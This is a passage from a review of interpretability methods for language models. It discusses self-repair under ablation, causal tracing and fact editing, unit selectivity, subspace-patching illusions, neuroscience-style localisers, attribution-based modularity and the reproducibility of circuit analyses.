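The ranking clearly predicts which removals hurt performance. The evidence for redundancy is weaker, because the model might tolerate losing 70 experts if they are interchangeable or if they do nothing for maths. A score of zero also does not show that the top 40 experts specialise in maths. Some of the most important experts contributed to every task, and a model without them might fail at everything, like the constantly drowsy patient.

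### Self-repair

Two measures of a component's importance often disagree. Its *direct effect* is how much its own output adds to the score of the correct next word, with everything else held fixed. Its *total effect* is the change in that score when the researcher ablates it and lets later layers respond. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating most layers of a 7-billion-weight language model lowered the score by less than the layer's direct effect, although ablation might be expected to do more damage because it can also disrupt later components that depend on the one removed.

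Researchers gave a language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some of the late perceptron layers, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in that score. The model had been trained without dropout, which some researchers had suspected of causing such self-repair.

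Rushing and Nanda measured the effect for individual heads on ordinary text, using

self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens it was larger than the head's direct effect, so the model predicted them better without the head.

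Self-repair can occur without another component taking over from the one removed. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a score and a later perceptron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Self-repair is the head's contribution minus this fall, or 0.7. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this reduced subtraction to a few neurons at a time. The neurons differed between prompts. For one head that the researchers examined closely, no neuron was among the ten most active in the repair on more than 16% of tokens.

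Self-repair can even come from rescaling. Before the model converts the final residual stream into scores, it divides the vector by a measure of its size. Ablating a head usually makes the vector smaller, so everything left in it counts for more. Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the divisor shrinks by a factor of 1.02. If nothing else responds, the change in score is

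(1.02 − 1) × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

The rescaling alone produces 0.29 of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They had to cap extreme values, however, and treat the figure as a rough guide. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping the divisor fixed while ablating.

Later layers also counteract earlier ones without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The pattern was absent early in training and appeared later.

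Patrawala and colleagues then doubled one layer's contribution, and the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution instead, the next layer often added some of it back. This is fairly good evidence that the next layer responds to the previous one, rather than both merely reacting to the same input. They suggest that layers add candidate features and later layers remove those that do not fit the context, but they did not test this. If they are right, a feature found in one layer's output may be gone after the next layer.

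A small total effect is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda argue that partial self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and will still stand out. That seems right for the largest contributors, but a researcher could easily misjudge a borderline one. Reporting the direct effect alongside the total effect at least shows where the two differ.

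### Tracing and editing facts

The best-known attempt to localise knowledge in a language model is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). They used *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, about 1,000 factual prompts, such as one about the location of the Space Needle. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, then restored the clean activation at one layer and one token at a time.

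The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 points, a normalised effect of 0.47. Late layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there. To separate the effects of perceptrons and attention, the researchers restored about ten neighbouring layers at once. At the subject's name, the perceptrons had a much larger effect than attention.

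"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that multilayer perceptrons in the middle layers recall facts about the subject of a prompt. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the weights of one such perceptron to replace a fact with a false one. The model usually gave the new answer, even when the question was reworded, and its answers about most other facts stayed the same.

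In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts where such an edit will work. If a fact is stored where tracing finds the largest effect, changing the weights there should work best. They measured tracing effects and editing success for the same facts at many layers and found almost no relation between them. Editing often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little effect. Some layers were better to edit than others, but knowing the tracing result as well as the layer barely improved predictions of whether an edit would succeed. They also tried other editing methods and several versions of the task. The only version with a noticeable relation closely resembled tracing itself, and the relation was still weak.

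The two results are compatible. Suppose only layer 15 normally adds information about Seattle to the vectors for "Space Needle", and attention heads read it at layer 30. An edit at layer 5, 15 or 25 could still add a strong enough signal for Paris to change the answer. Tracing shows that restoring an activation is enough to recover part of the answer on a corrupted prompt, and a successful edit shows that changing certain weights is enough to produce a different answer. Neither method shows that the fact is stored only at the location it identifies, and tracing could still be right about the unedited model even if it doesn't predict which edits succeed.

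The tracing result also depends on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2024) found that adding noise and swapping in a different subject can identify different components. Noise produces vectors that do not correspond to any word, so the model may behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the missing fact. Swapping subjects avoids this, but the result depends on which subject the researchers choose.

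Later work suggests that a successful edit is even weaker evidence for localisation. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied heads that seemed to control whether a model answered truthfully. Edits to those heads worked, but edits optimised for randomly chosen heads could work as well as retraining the whole model. Random locations are therefore a useful null baseline for edits, as random networks are for probes.

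Localisation may still help when an edit must do more than change one answer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared edits to components that seemed to look up a fact with edits to components chosen for their effect on the output. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the researchers asked for the fact in a different format or tried to retrain the model to recall it. This supports choosing a location by its proposed role in the computation rather than by the size of its patching effect alone.

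### Selective units and important units

A unit that responds to only one kind of input is an obvious candidate for a localisation claim. Morcos and colleagues tested whether such units matter more than others, using a measure borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (highest class average − average of the other classes) ÷ (their sum)

A unit that averages 0.8 for cats, its preferred class, and 0.2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.6. A selectivity of 0 means the unit responds equally to every class, and 1 means it responds to only one.

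One study ablated units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095. In a larger network that classified small photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, although most of this effect came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ablating selective units did no more damage than ablating others.

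One weakness of this test is that it measured damage over all classes together. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so losing the network's only means of recognising one of them would lower overall accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes a later analysis by Zhou and colleagues, who measured the damage to the class that suffered most. By this measure, removing more selective units did somewhat more damage, with a correlation of about −0.22 between selectivity and the change in accuracy. Some were critical for a single class, while many others were unimportant.

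Ablation can also mislead when units are redundant. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues confirmed the original result for single units, but found signs that selectivity was mildly beneficial when they removed many units in succession. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity instead of ablating units. They could reduce selectivity considerably without lowering accuracy, and in some cases accuracy rose. A network therefore doesn't need highly selective units to perform well, but an existing network may still use the ones it has.

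A function can also be separate from others without having its own units. Suppose one task uses the sum of two units' activations and another uses their difference. Ablating either unit damages both tasks. Removing the direction in which the two activations rise together damages only the first task, and removing the direction in which one rises as the other falls damages only the second.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such directions in networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. One task required responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another required choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They trained two kinds of network, which differed in the function that turns a unit's input into its output (softplus or tanh). For each kind, they scored how close the ablations came to a double dissociation,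 with a penalty for collateral damage:

| What they ablated | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Groups of directions at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Groups of directions at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Earlier researchers had found that the tanh network's units were not specialised and concluded that it lacked modules. The ablations show that the two tasks are partly separable in that network, though less so than in the softplus network. Saha and colleagues found the directions through a search, but tested them on data not used in that search.

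Saha and colleagues' evidence about vision and language models is weaker than their paper's summary suggests. They write there that ablation separates an image's content from its style, and a sentence's grammar from its meaning. But their main experiments on these models tested whether inputs with similar activations in one subspace (a set of directions) shared content, style, grammar or meaning. This supports a claim about what information the subspace carries, but not about how the model uses it. Saha and colleagues list measuring the effect on behaviour as a next step.

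### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers can patch a subspace by copying only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions. They often use a program to search for the directions that change the output most reliably. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a search can find a direction that the model doesn't normally use.

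Their argument works even in a network with three hidden units. An input x sets the units to x, 0 and x, and the output is

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0.

An input of 1 produces the activity (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 produces (5, 0, 5). If we run the network on an input of 1 and patch in activity from an input of 5, using only the direction in which the first two units rise together, the patch adds 2 to each of those units. The patched activity is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

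The patch has a normalised effect of 1, yet it doesn't change the only unit that normally produces the output. Instead, it uses the first unit's information to activate a pathway that is otherwise dormant. Patching either of the first two units alone has no effect, which reveals the problem in this case. The activity (3, 2, 1) is also unnatural, since the second unit is 0 for every input.

Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in real language models, including in factual recall. They connected it to editing, because a small change to one layer's weights can also alter the answer through a pathway the model was not using. This may be one reason Hase and colleagues could edit facts where tracing had found little.

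In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected to Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion. They showed that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under this definition, so the test can reject directions that Makelov's team would accept. They attributed the examples in real models to how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated the search.

The three-unit network proves that a perfect patching result can be misleading, and the reply does not change that. The reply does weaken the case for rejecting a direction merely because part of it has no effect on the output, which may be true of many directions in a large layer. The most useful check is whether the part that does affect the output also varies with the input when nobody intervenes. In the three-unit network that part does not vary, because the second unit stays at 0.

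Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that common interventions often produce activations unlike any that the model produces by itself. Some of these departures are harmless because later layers are insensitive to them, but others activate dormant pathways. They add a penalty to the search for interventions to keep patched activations close to natural ones. This makes a misleading result less likely but cannot rule one out, since an activation close to natural ones can still have an unusual effect.

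Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can succeed even on random networks, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes. The proof allows the researcher to transform the activations in very complicated ways before patching them, so it has little bearing on simply copying the output of a single head. A search restricted to linear directions is more flexible than copying a head but less flexible than the transformations in the proof. A researcher can find out how much the search itself contributes to a result by running it on a network with random weights.

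## Brain-imaging localisers applied to language models

A researcher must choose which part of a network to ablate. Neuroscientists have a standard tool for selecting brain regions, the functional localiser. Several groups have now used it on language models, sometimes with the same sentences and stories that people read in the scanner.

### Finding language units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave models 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 strings of 12 non-words, the contrast that finds the language network in people. (A person in the scanner typically reads 96 of each.) They recorded the size of each unit's activation in the output of every layer, and calculated a Welch t-test for each unit:

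t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) ÷ √(s₁² ÷ n₁ + s₂² ÷ n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations across items in the two conditions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items. If a unit averages 0.9 on sentences and 0.6 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both, t is the difference of 0.3 divided by its standard error of 0.046, or about 6.6. A model has no scanner noise, so the spread comes from differences between items.

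They then ranked all the units in a model by t and called the top 1% its language network. They did this in 18 models and ablated the language network in 10 of them. As a control, they ablated the same number of units drawn at random from the rest of the model, with three draws per model. They measured the damage on two grammar tests and one broader test of language understanding.

All the models normally complete "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". After ablation of the top 1% of its language units, Mistral 7B mostly repeated the word "fool", but it still gave the usual ending after ablation of a random 1%. Ablating only the top 0.125% lowered performance on the three tests by d = 0.8, compared with d = 0.1 for random units. These effect sizes are standardised, so they do not show how many percentage points performance fell.

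The units also responded as expected to sentences and non-words that had not been used to select them, which rules out double dipping. As in the human language network, they responded most to sentences and least to scrambled non-words. They also responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code.

This is good evidence that the units respond selectively to language and that removing them does unusual damage, but it does not show that the damage is confined to language. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without these units cannot understand a written question, so it fails every task they could give it. By contrast, people with damage to the language network can often still do arithmetic or reason about other people's beliefs.

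### A ranking always returns something

The version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in all. Selecting the top 1% always gives about 1,311 units, even if none is selective for language. A researcher who split the 240 sentences into two random halves and compared them would also select about 1,311 units. If no unit had a real preference, the selected ones would still have t-values above about 2.3, and the highest would probably be above 4.

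With a Bonferroni correction for 131,072 one-sided tests, a unit needs a t-value of about 5.0 to pass the significance threshold, and the number that pass could be zero or 50,000. AlKhamissi and colleagues used a corrected threshold to show how selectivity varies across layers, but they chose the units to ablate by rank.

Selecting units by rank has an advantage for ablation, because it removes the same share of every model. A significance threshold would also become too lenient with enough sentences, as it does in brain imaging with enough people. The corrected threshold corresponds to an effect size of d = 0.46 with 240 items per condition, but would correspond to about 0.07 with 10,000. A better rule would require a minimum effect size, fixed in advance, and then cap the number of units.

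The number of items also affects how many of the top-ranked units are there by chance. Suppose 1,000 of the 131,072 units really do respond more strongly to the target condition, with d = 1, and the others show no difference. Selecting the top 1% gives a list of 1,311 units, however many items are used. With 240 items per condition, the list will contain essentially all 1,000 real units and about 311 others. With ten items per condition, it will contain only about 350 real units and more than 900 selected by chance.

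### Outlier units and zero ablation

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) objected that the language network might consist of units with unusually large activations. In some models, a few units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and storing these values less precisely can ruin the model's performance. A method that selects units by large differences in activation may select these. Setting them to zero would damage almost any ability, even if they had nothing to do with language.

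The argument about selection is weaker than it looks, because large activations alone do not move a unit up the ranking. Multiplying a unit's activations by 20 also multiplies their standard deviation by 20, so t stays the same. A unit with large activations will still rank highly if they differ reliably between sentences and non-words.

The argument about ablation is harder to dismiss, because random controls include few such units. Suppose ten units in each layer are outliers, making 320 in the Llama model. A random 1% of units will contain about three of them. If the top 1% contained 50, ablating it would do much more damage than ablating random units, even if the other 1,261 did nothing for language.

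A control set of matched units would test this. For each language unit, the researcher picks another unit in the same layer whose activation has a similar average size and spread but a t near zero. They then replace the activations in each set with their averages, or with values from other sentences, instead of zeros. The outlier explanation is probably right if the two sets do equal damage, and probably wrong if the language units still do much more.

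### Units for grammatical agreement

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) looked for units that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They tested seven language models on 67 grammatical phenomena, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each, and selected the top 1% of units by t-value.

They checked reliability by choosing the units twice, from separate halves of the pairs. Depending on the phenomenon, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, where random sets would share 1%. They then took only the grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random and repeated the procedure, and the overlap fell to 1.03%. If the ranking favoured outliers regardless of the labels, the same units would have been chosen in both halves again.

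This null baseline takes little compute, and any study that uses a ranking could include it. It does not detect superficial differences between the conditions, because shuffling the labels removes them along with the grammatical difference. The researchers did not create the sentences or templates specially for the localiser, but sentences built from a template may share quirks that separate the two conditions in both halves. They therefore also compared their units with units found using other sentence collections, and the overlap was again above chance.

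Ablating the top units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. Ablating the selected units also did more damage when the researchers replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros, so zero ablation does not explain the difference. However, the average drop was 20.9 points in Gemma and only 0.8 in DeepSeek, less than the overall average for random units. Across phenomena, how consistently the localiser found the same units was not significantly related to how much damage removing them did. A localiser can therefore be highly reliable and still select units whose removal barely affects the model's accuracy.

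The results support a claim about agreement better than one about grammar in general. English has agreement between subjects and verbs ("the keys are"), between determiners and nouns ("these boys") and between pronouns and the people they refer to ("Katherine … herself"). Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that phenomena of each type shared 15–23% of their units with the other types of agreement, but only 6–8% with other phenomena. Phenomena within some traditional categories shared few units. Those involving quantifiers, for example, shared about 2% with one another. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena.

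### Theory of mind and arithmetic

Localisers have been much less successful with reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried the standard theory-of-mind contrast, which compares ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or signs. In four of ten models, ablating the top 1% of units impaired reasoning about beliefs more than ablating random units did. They also looked for units involved in demanding mental work by comparing hard with easy arithmetic. In three of ten models, ablating these units did more damage on harder maths problems, as expected.

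Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested both localisers more thoroughly in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They used 16 models with 3 to 90 billion weights: 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. The theory-of-mind localiser again had ten stories per condition. The researchers set the top 1% of units to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing 15 random draws of units and from zeroing the 1% of units with the lowest activation on the task.

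Removing the top units did not reduce performance significantly more than removing the control units on any of the six benchmarks. On one set of maths problems, removing the low-activation units did significantly more damage than removing the top ones. Units with low activation on the localiser items may still respond to something in the maths problems that the localiser's simple arithmetic did not contain.

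The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence by itself. The researchers compared conditions across 11 models. A test with that many models has 80% power only if the difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. With the five vision-language models, the difference has to be at least about 1.7 standard deviations.

A cross-task test gave stronger evidence against the localisers. If they worked, removing the theory-of-mind units should reduce performance on theory-of-mind tasks more than removing the arithmetic units does. But removing the arithmetic units reduced performance more on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks. Comparing the arithmetic units only with random ones on maths problems could not have revealed this.

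The theory-of-mind study by Tsvilodub and colleagues, which tested 20 models, addressed several of these weaknesses. They used a language model to write 100 new items for each condition, and based the conditions on four kinds of story and game from brain-imaging experiments. They selected only units that passed a significance test corrected for multiple comparisons, and if more than 1% of units passed, they kept the top 1%. One of their localisers often selected fewer than 1% of units, whereas ranking alone would always have selected the full 1%.

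They compared removing these units with removing an equal number of the least selective ones, chosen from units that had failed the significance test. Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks slightly more, by 0.06 in their regression (95% interval 0.02 to 0.11). A regression of this type normally works in log-odds, so for a model with 70% accuracy the difference would be a little over one percentage point. Three of the eight localisers produced most of this difference.

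The evidence that these units are specific to theory of mind is even weaker. Removing them had a similar effect on entity tracking (following where objects are in a story). False-belief stories also require entity tracking, because someone moves an object while its owner is away. The units may therefore help the model track the object rather than the owner's beliefs about it.

### Choosing neurons by their effect on the answer

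In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) reported much clearer separation using a different method of choosing units. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. In people, these domains depend on largely separate brain networks.

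Each task consisted of minimal pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers. One pair was 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Another was about how Ali feels after winning a competition and after losing it. The researchers used attribution patching to estimate how much each neuron in the perceptrons contributed to the difference in the answer. For each task they kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

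They then measured the overlap between tasks (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either). It averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each set has 2,000 neurons, two tasks share about 457 neurons within a domain and 117 across domains, while two random sets would share about two. The domains are therefore largely separate, but they share far more neurons than chance would produce.

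To test whether the neurons matter, Han and colleagues chose them using one task and ablated them during another. They replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the other prompt in the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 when they were not.

| Domain | Tasks | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
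|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 gives most weight to formal reasoning, because its 20 tasks form far more pairs than the eight or nine in each of the other domains. If each domain counts equally, the average falls to about 19. Many of the formal tasks are also very similar, such as the same sums written in digits and in words. For social reasoning, the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

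The separation also depends on how many neurons the researcher keeps. The overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between domains with the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times with the top 5%. Specialisation seems to be a property of the few neurons with the largest estimated effects, so it would be misleading to say that the whole model divides into four parts.

### What the controls rule out

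The content of the tasks might have produced this pattern, since physical problems mention objects and social problems mention people. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that can do the language tasks but fails the reasoning ones. Within-domain overlap was still 2.7 times the cross-domain overlap, but mostly because of the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was borderline significant.

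This makes it unlikely that the prompts alone separate the three kinds of reasoning, but the evidence is less decisive than the paper suggests. The supplement describes GPT-2's effect as "an order of magnitude weaker", but the reported figures are d = 0.37 for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for the large models. GPT-2 also differs from them in size and training, and may be worse at distinguishing topics as well as at reasoning. A version of one of the six models with random weights, or from early in its training, would be a closer comparison.

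They also grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were in wording or meaning, using four measures, and checked how well the groups matched the four domains. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78, while the best of the four prompt measures scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than prompt similarity could explain.

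Neither control accounts for similarity between the answers. The researchers measured each neuron's contribution at the last token before the answer, when the model is about to write it. Suppose a neuron raises the score of "7" whenever the model has computed 7 as the answer, whether by adding, counting or following a computer program. Arithmetic and code tasks would then share this neuron without sharing any step of the reasoning. Physical questions with numerical answers would help test this, because the neuron should appear in that domain too.

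### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Items | How it chose units | Comparison | Extra damage from chosen units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues, language | 240 per condition | Top 1% by t | Random units | Large |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues, theory of mind | 10 per condition | Top 1% by t | Random units | In 4 of 10 models |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues, grammar | 500 pairs | Top 1% by t | Random units | About 6 points |
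| Jamaa and colleagues, theory of mind | 10 per condition | Top 1% | Random and low-activation units | Not significant |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues, theory of mind | 100 per condition | Significant t, at most 1% | Least selective units | Small |
| Han and colleagues, four domains | Usually about 1,000 pairs per task | Top 0.1% by attribution | Neurons from other domains | About 23 points |

The small number of stories is an obvious possible explanation. In the earlier calculation, with ten items per condition, most of the units in the top 1% were there by chance, and the same may be true of the real list. But Tsvilodub and colleagues used ten times as many items, and their effect was still small. More items would help a localiser find the units that distinguish false beliefs from outdated photographs, but a model might not use those units to answer questions about beliefs.

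The selection method probably matters more. A contrast finds units that respond differently to two kinds of input, while attribution also estimates whether changing a unit would affect the answer. Han and colleagues therefore began with neurons that already had a large estimated causal effect on one task. Their finding that the same neurons mattered for related tasks is still informative, because they did not use those tasks to choose the neurons.

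The studies also divided the models into different kinds of unit. The contrast studies used coordinates of the residual stream. Setting one coordinate to zero removes everything earlier layers have written there, which may include information about several functions. Han and colleagues used the hidden neurons inside the perceptrons, before their outputs join the stream. If a function is confined to a few hidden neurons that each write to many coordinates, only a search of the neurons will show that it is localised.

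This may also explain a conflict between findings on language. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that models could do nothing useful without their language units, whereas removing Han and colleagues' language neurons hardly affected reasoning. Comparing sentences with non-words should find anything that helps a model process ordinary text, whereas comparing "the key" with "the keys" should find only what distinguishes singular from plural, which a model can lose and still follow an argument. In one demonstration, a model without its language neurons correctly explained how heat affects a rubber band, but made grammatical mistakes. Without its physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached the wrong conclusions. This resembles a double dissociation, but the researchers tested only one question and removed the top 5% of neurons instead of 0.1%.

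The type of ablation changes the size of the effects more than their direction. Han and colleagues compared three methods in one of the six models. Replacing the activations of the formal-reasoning neurons with values from the other prompt lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, compared with 8.0 for average values and 6.2 for zeros. Values from the other prompt push the model towards a specific wrong answer, so a larger drop is unsurprising. Under all three methods, ablating any domain's neurons lowered accuracy more on tasks in that domain than on tasks in other domains. Zero ablation can therefore reveal specialisation when the researcher has chosen the right neurons, and it is unlikely to be the main reason that Jamaa and colleagues found none.

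Model ability is harder to assess. Han and colleagues tested a model on a task only if it answered both prompts correctly in at least 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. This avoids looking for a mechanism that may not exist, but it limits their conclusion to tasks the models do well. If a model scores 55% on a question with two options, removing the right units can lower its accuracy by only five points before it reaches chance. Size alone does not explain the disagreement, since Jamaa and colleagues included models with 70 to 90 billion weights, and Tsvilodub and colleagues found no credible difference in the effect between smaller and larger models.

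The scoring method may also matter. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, while Jamaa and colleagues had it write out an answer. A damaged model might still assign the right answer the highest probability but fail to write it in the required form. Such failures would add errors to every condition, including the controls, and make a specific effect harder to detect.

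Using minimal pairs and selecting components by their causal effects do not guarantee clear modules either. Hanna and colleagues searched five models for circuits, sets of components and connections that can perform a task on their own, using five tasks that tested grammar and word meaning and five that required facts or reasoning. The median overlap between circuits for two language tasks was 0.15, barely higher than the 0.11 between circuits for a language task and a reasoning task. But circuits for language tasks performed other language tasks better than reasoning tasks. The researchers treated each perceptron as a single component, so two tasks that used different neurons in the same perceptron would appear to share it. The models were also smaller, with 2 to 8 billion weights.

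Contrasts and attribution both gave their clearest results for language and weak or inconsistent results for social reasoning. Their results differ most for mathematics, where the arithmetic localiser failed in most models but attribution found neurons with large and fairly specific effects. A direct test would be to use the same models and maths problems to choose one set of hidden neurons by contrast and another by attribution, then ablate each alongside matched controls. If only ablating the neurons chosen by attribution caused specific damage, the problem would be choosing neurons by their response. If both ablations did, the earlier failure would more likely be due to the localiser's simple sums or its use of the residual stream.

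## Repeated circuit analyses and systems whose workings are known

A localiser or an attribution ranking gives a researcher a list of components. Researchers who look for a *circuit* also try to work out how the components connect and what each one does. They usually claim that specific components perform specific steps of a computation, which takes more evidence to support than a claim that the components respond to an input or affect the output.

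### A circuit for choosing a name

The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model, which has 144 attention heads, gives "Mary" a higher score than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average difference of 3.56. Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification.

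The researchers worked backwards from the answer. They looked for heads whose output directly changed the score, then for heads that influenced those, and so on. At each stage they copied activations from a sentence with different names along one chosen route, a method called path patching. They arrived at a circuit of 26 heads, with three main steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
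2. Other heads use this to make later heads attend less to "John".
3. Heads called *name movers* copy the name that still receives attention, "Mary", to the output.

To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names. They left all the perceptrons running, and the model cannot do the task without them, so the circuit explains only what the heads contribute.

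*Faithfulness* is how closely a circuit run on its own reproduces the whole model's behaviour. This circuit's average score was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the effect. An average can hide errors on individual sentences, since a circuit that scored 7 on half the sentences and 0 on the rest would average 3.5, which is even closer to the model's score.

Faithfulness also cannot show whether a circuit is missing parts. When the researchers removed all the name movers, the model's score fell by only 5% because other heads took over. A smaller circuit without these backup heads came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full circuit did, so it would have been the better explanation if judged on faithfulness alone.

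Wang and colleagues therefore also tested *completeness*, which requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same heads are removed from both. When they removed a whole group of heads, the smaller circuit did badly and the full circuit did well. But when they searched for the most damaging set of heads to remove, they found gaps of up to 3.09 between the full circuit and the model, nearly as large as the model's original score, so the full circuit is incomplete. It did better on *minimality*, which requires every component to contribute something. For each head, they found a set of other heads to remove first so that removing that head then changed the score by at least 1% of its original value.

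The best evidence for the proposed steps came from testing a prediction. If the model finds the answer by discounting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence that mentioned Mary raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while the rate was 0.4% with a similar sentence that mentioned John. This supports the claim that the model discounts repeated names, but it is weaker evidence about which heads do so.

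### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

Finding that circuit by hand was slow, so researchers now mostly use programs. A typical program estimates how much each connection between components matters and keeps the most important ones. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections by one common count. The analyst still has to choose how to score the connections, what to replace the discarded connections with, how to measure success and how large a circuit to accept.

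*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a preprint from August, measured how much these choices matter for the indirect-object task. Mahale wanted to know whether circuits could support the technical documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems, where two competent analysts should file compatible accounts. The study took every option from published software and fixed its analysis plan in advance. It combined six ways of scoring connections, seven kinds of ablation, up to four kinds of altered prompt, four measures of success, three thresholds, two sets of prompt wordings and five samples of prompts, for a total of 15,840 settings. This is a much larger version of the brain-imaging study in which 70 teams analysed the same scans.

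Only 7,561 of the settings produced a circuit that passed the threshold. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%. A fixed set of rules then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour occurs and how many components it involves, such as "late layers, few components".

The *flip rate* is the probability that two circuits picked at random produce different statements:

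F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) ÷ [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of circuits, n is the number that produce a given statement, and the sum runs over all statements. Suppose ten circuits produce "early layers" five times, "late layers" three times and "middle layers" twice. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, 20 + 6 + 2 = 28 agree, so the flip rate is 1 − 28 ÷ 90, or 69%.

The flip rate for the 7,561 circuits was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the circuits, attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, attributed it to a few components in late layers.

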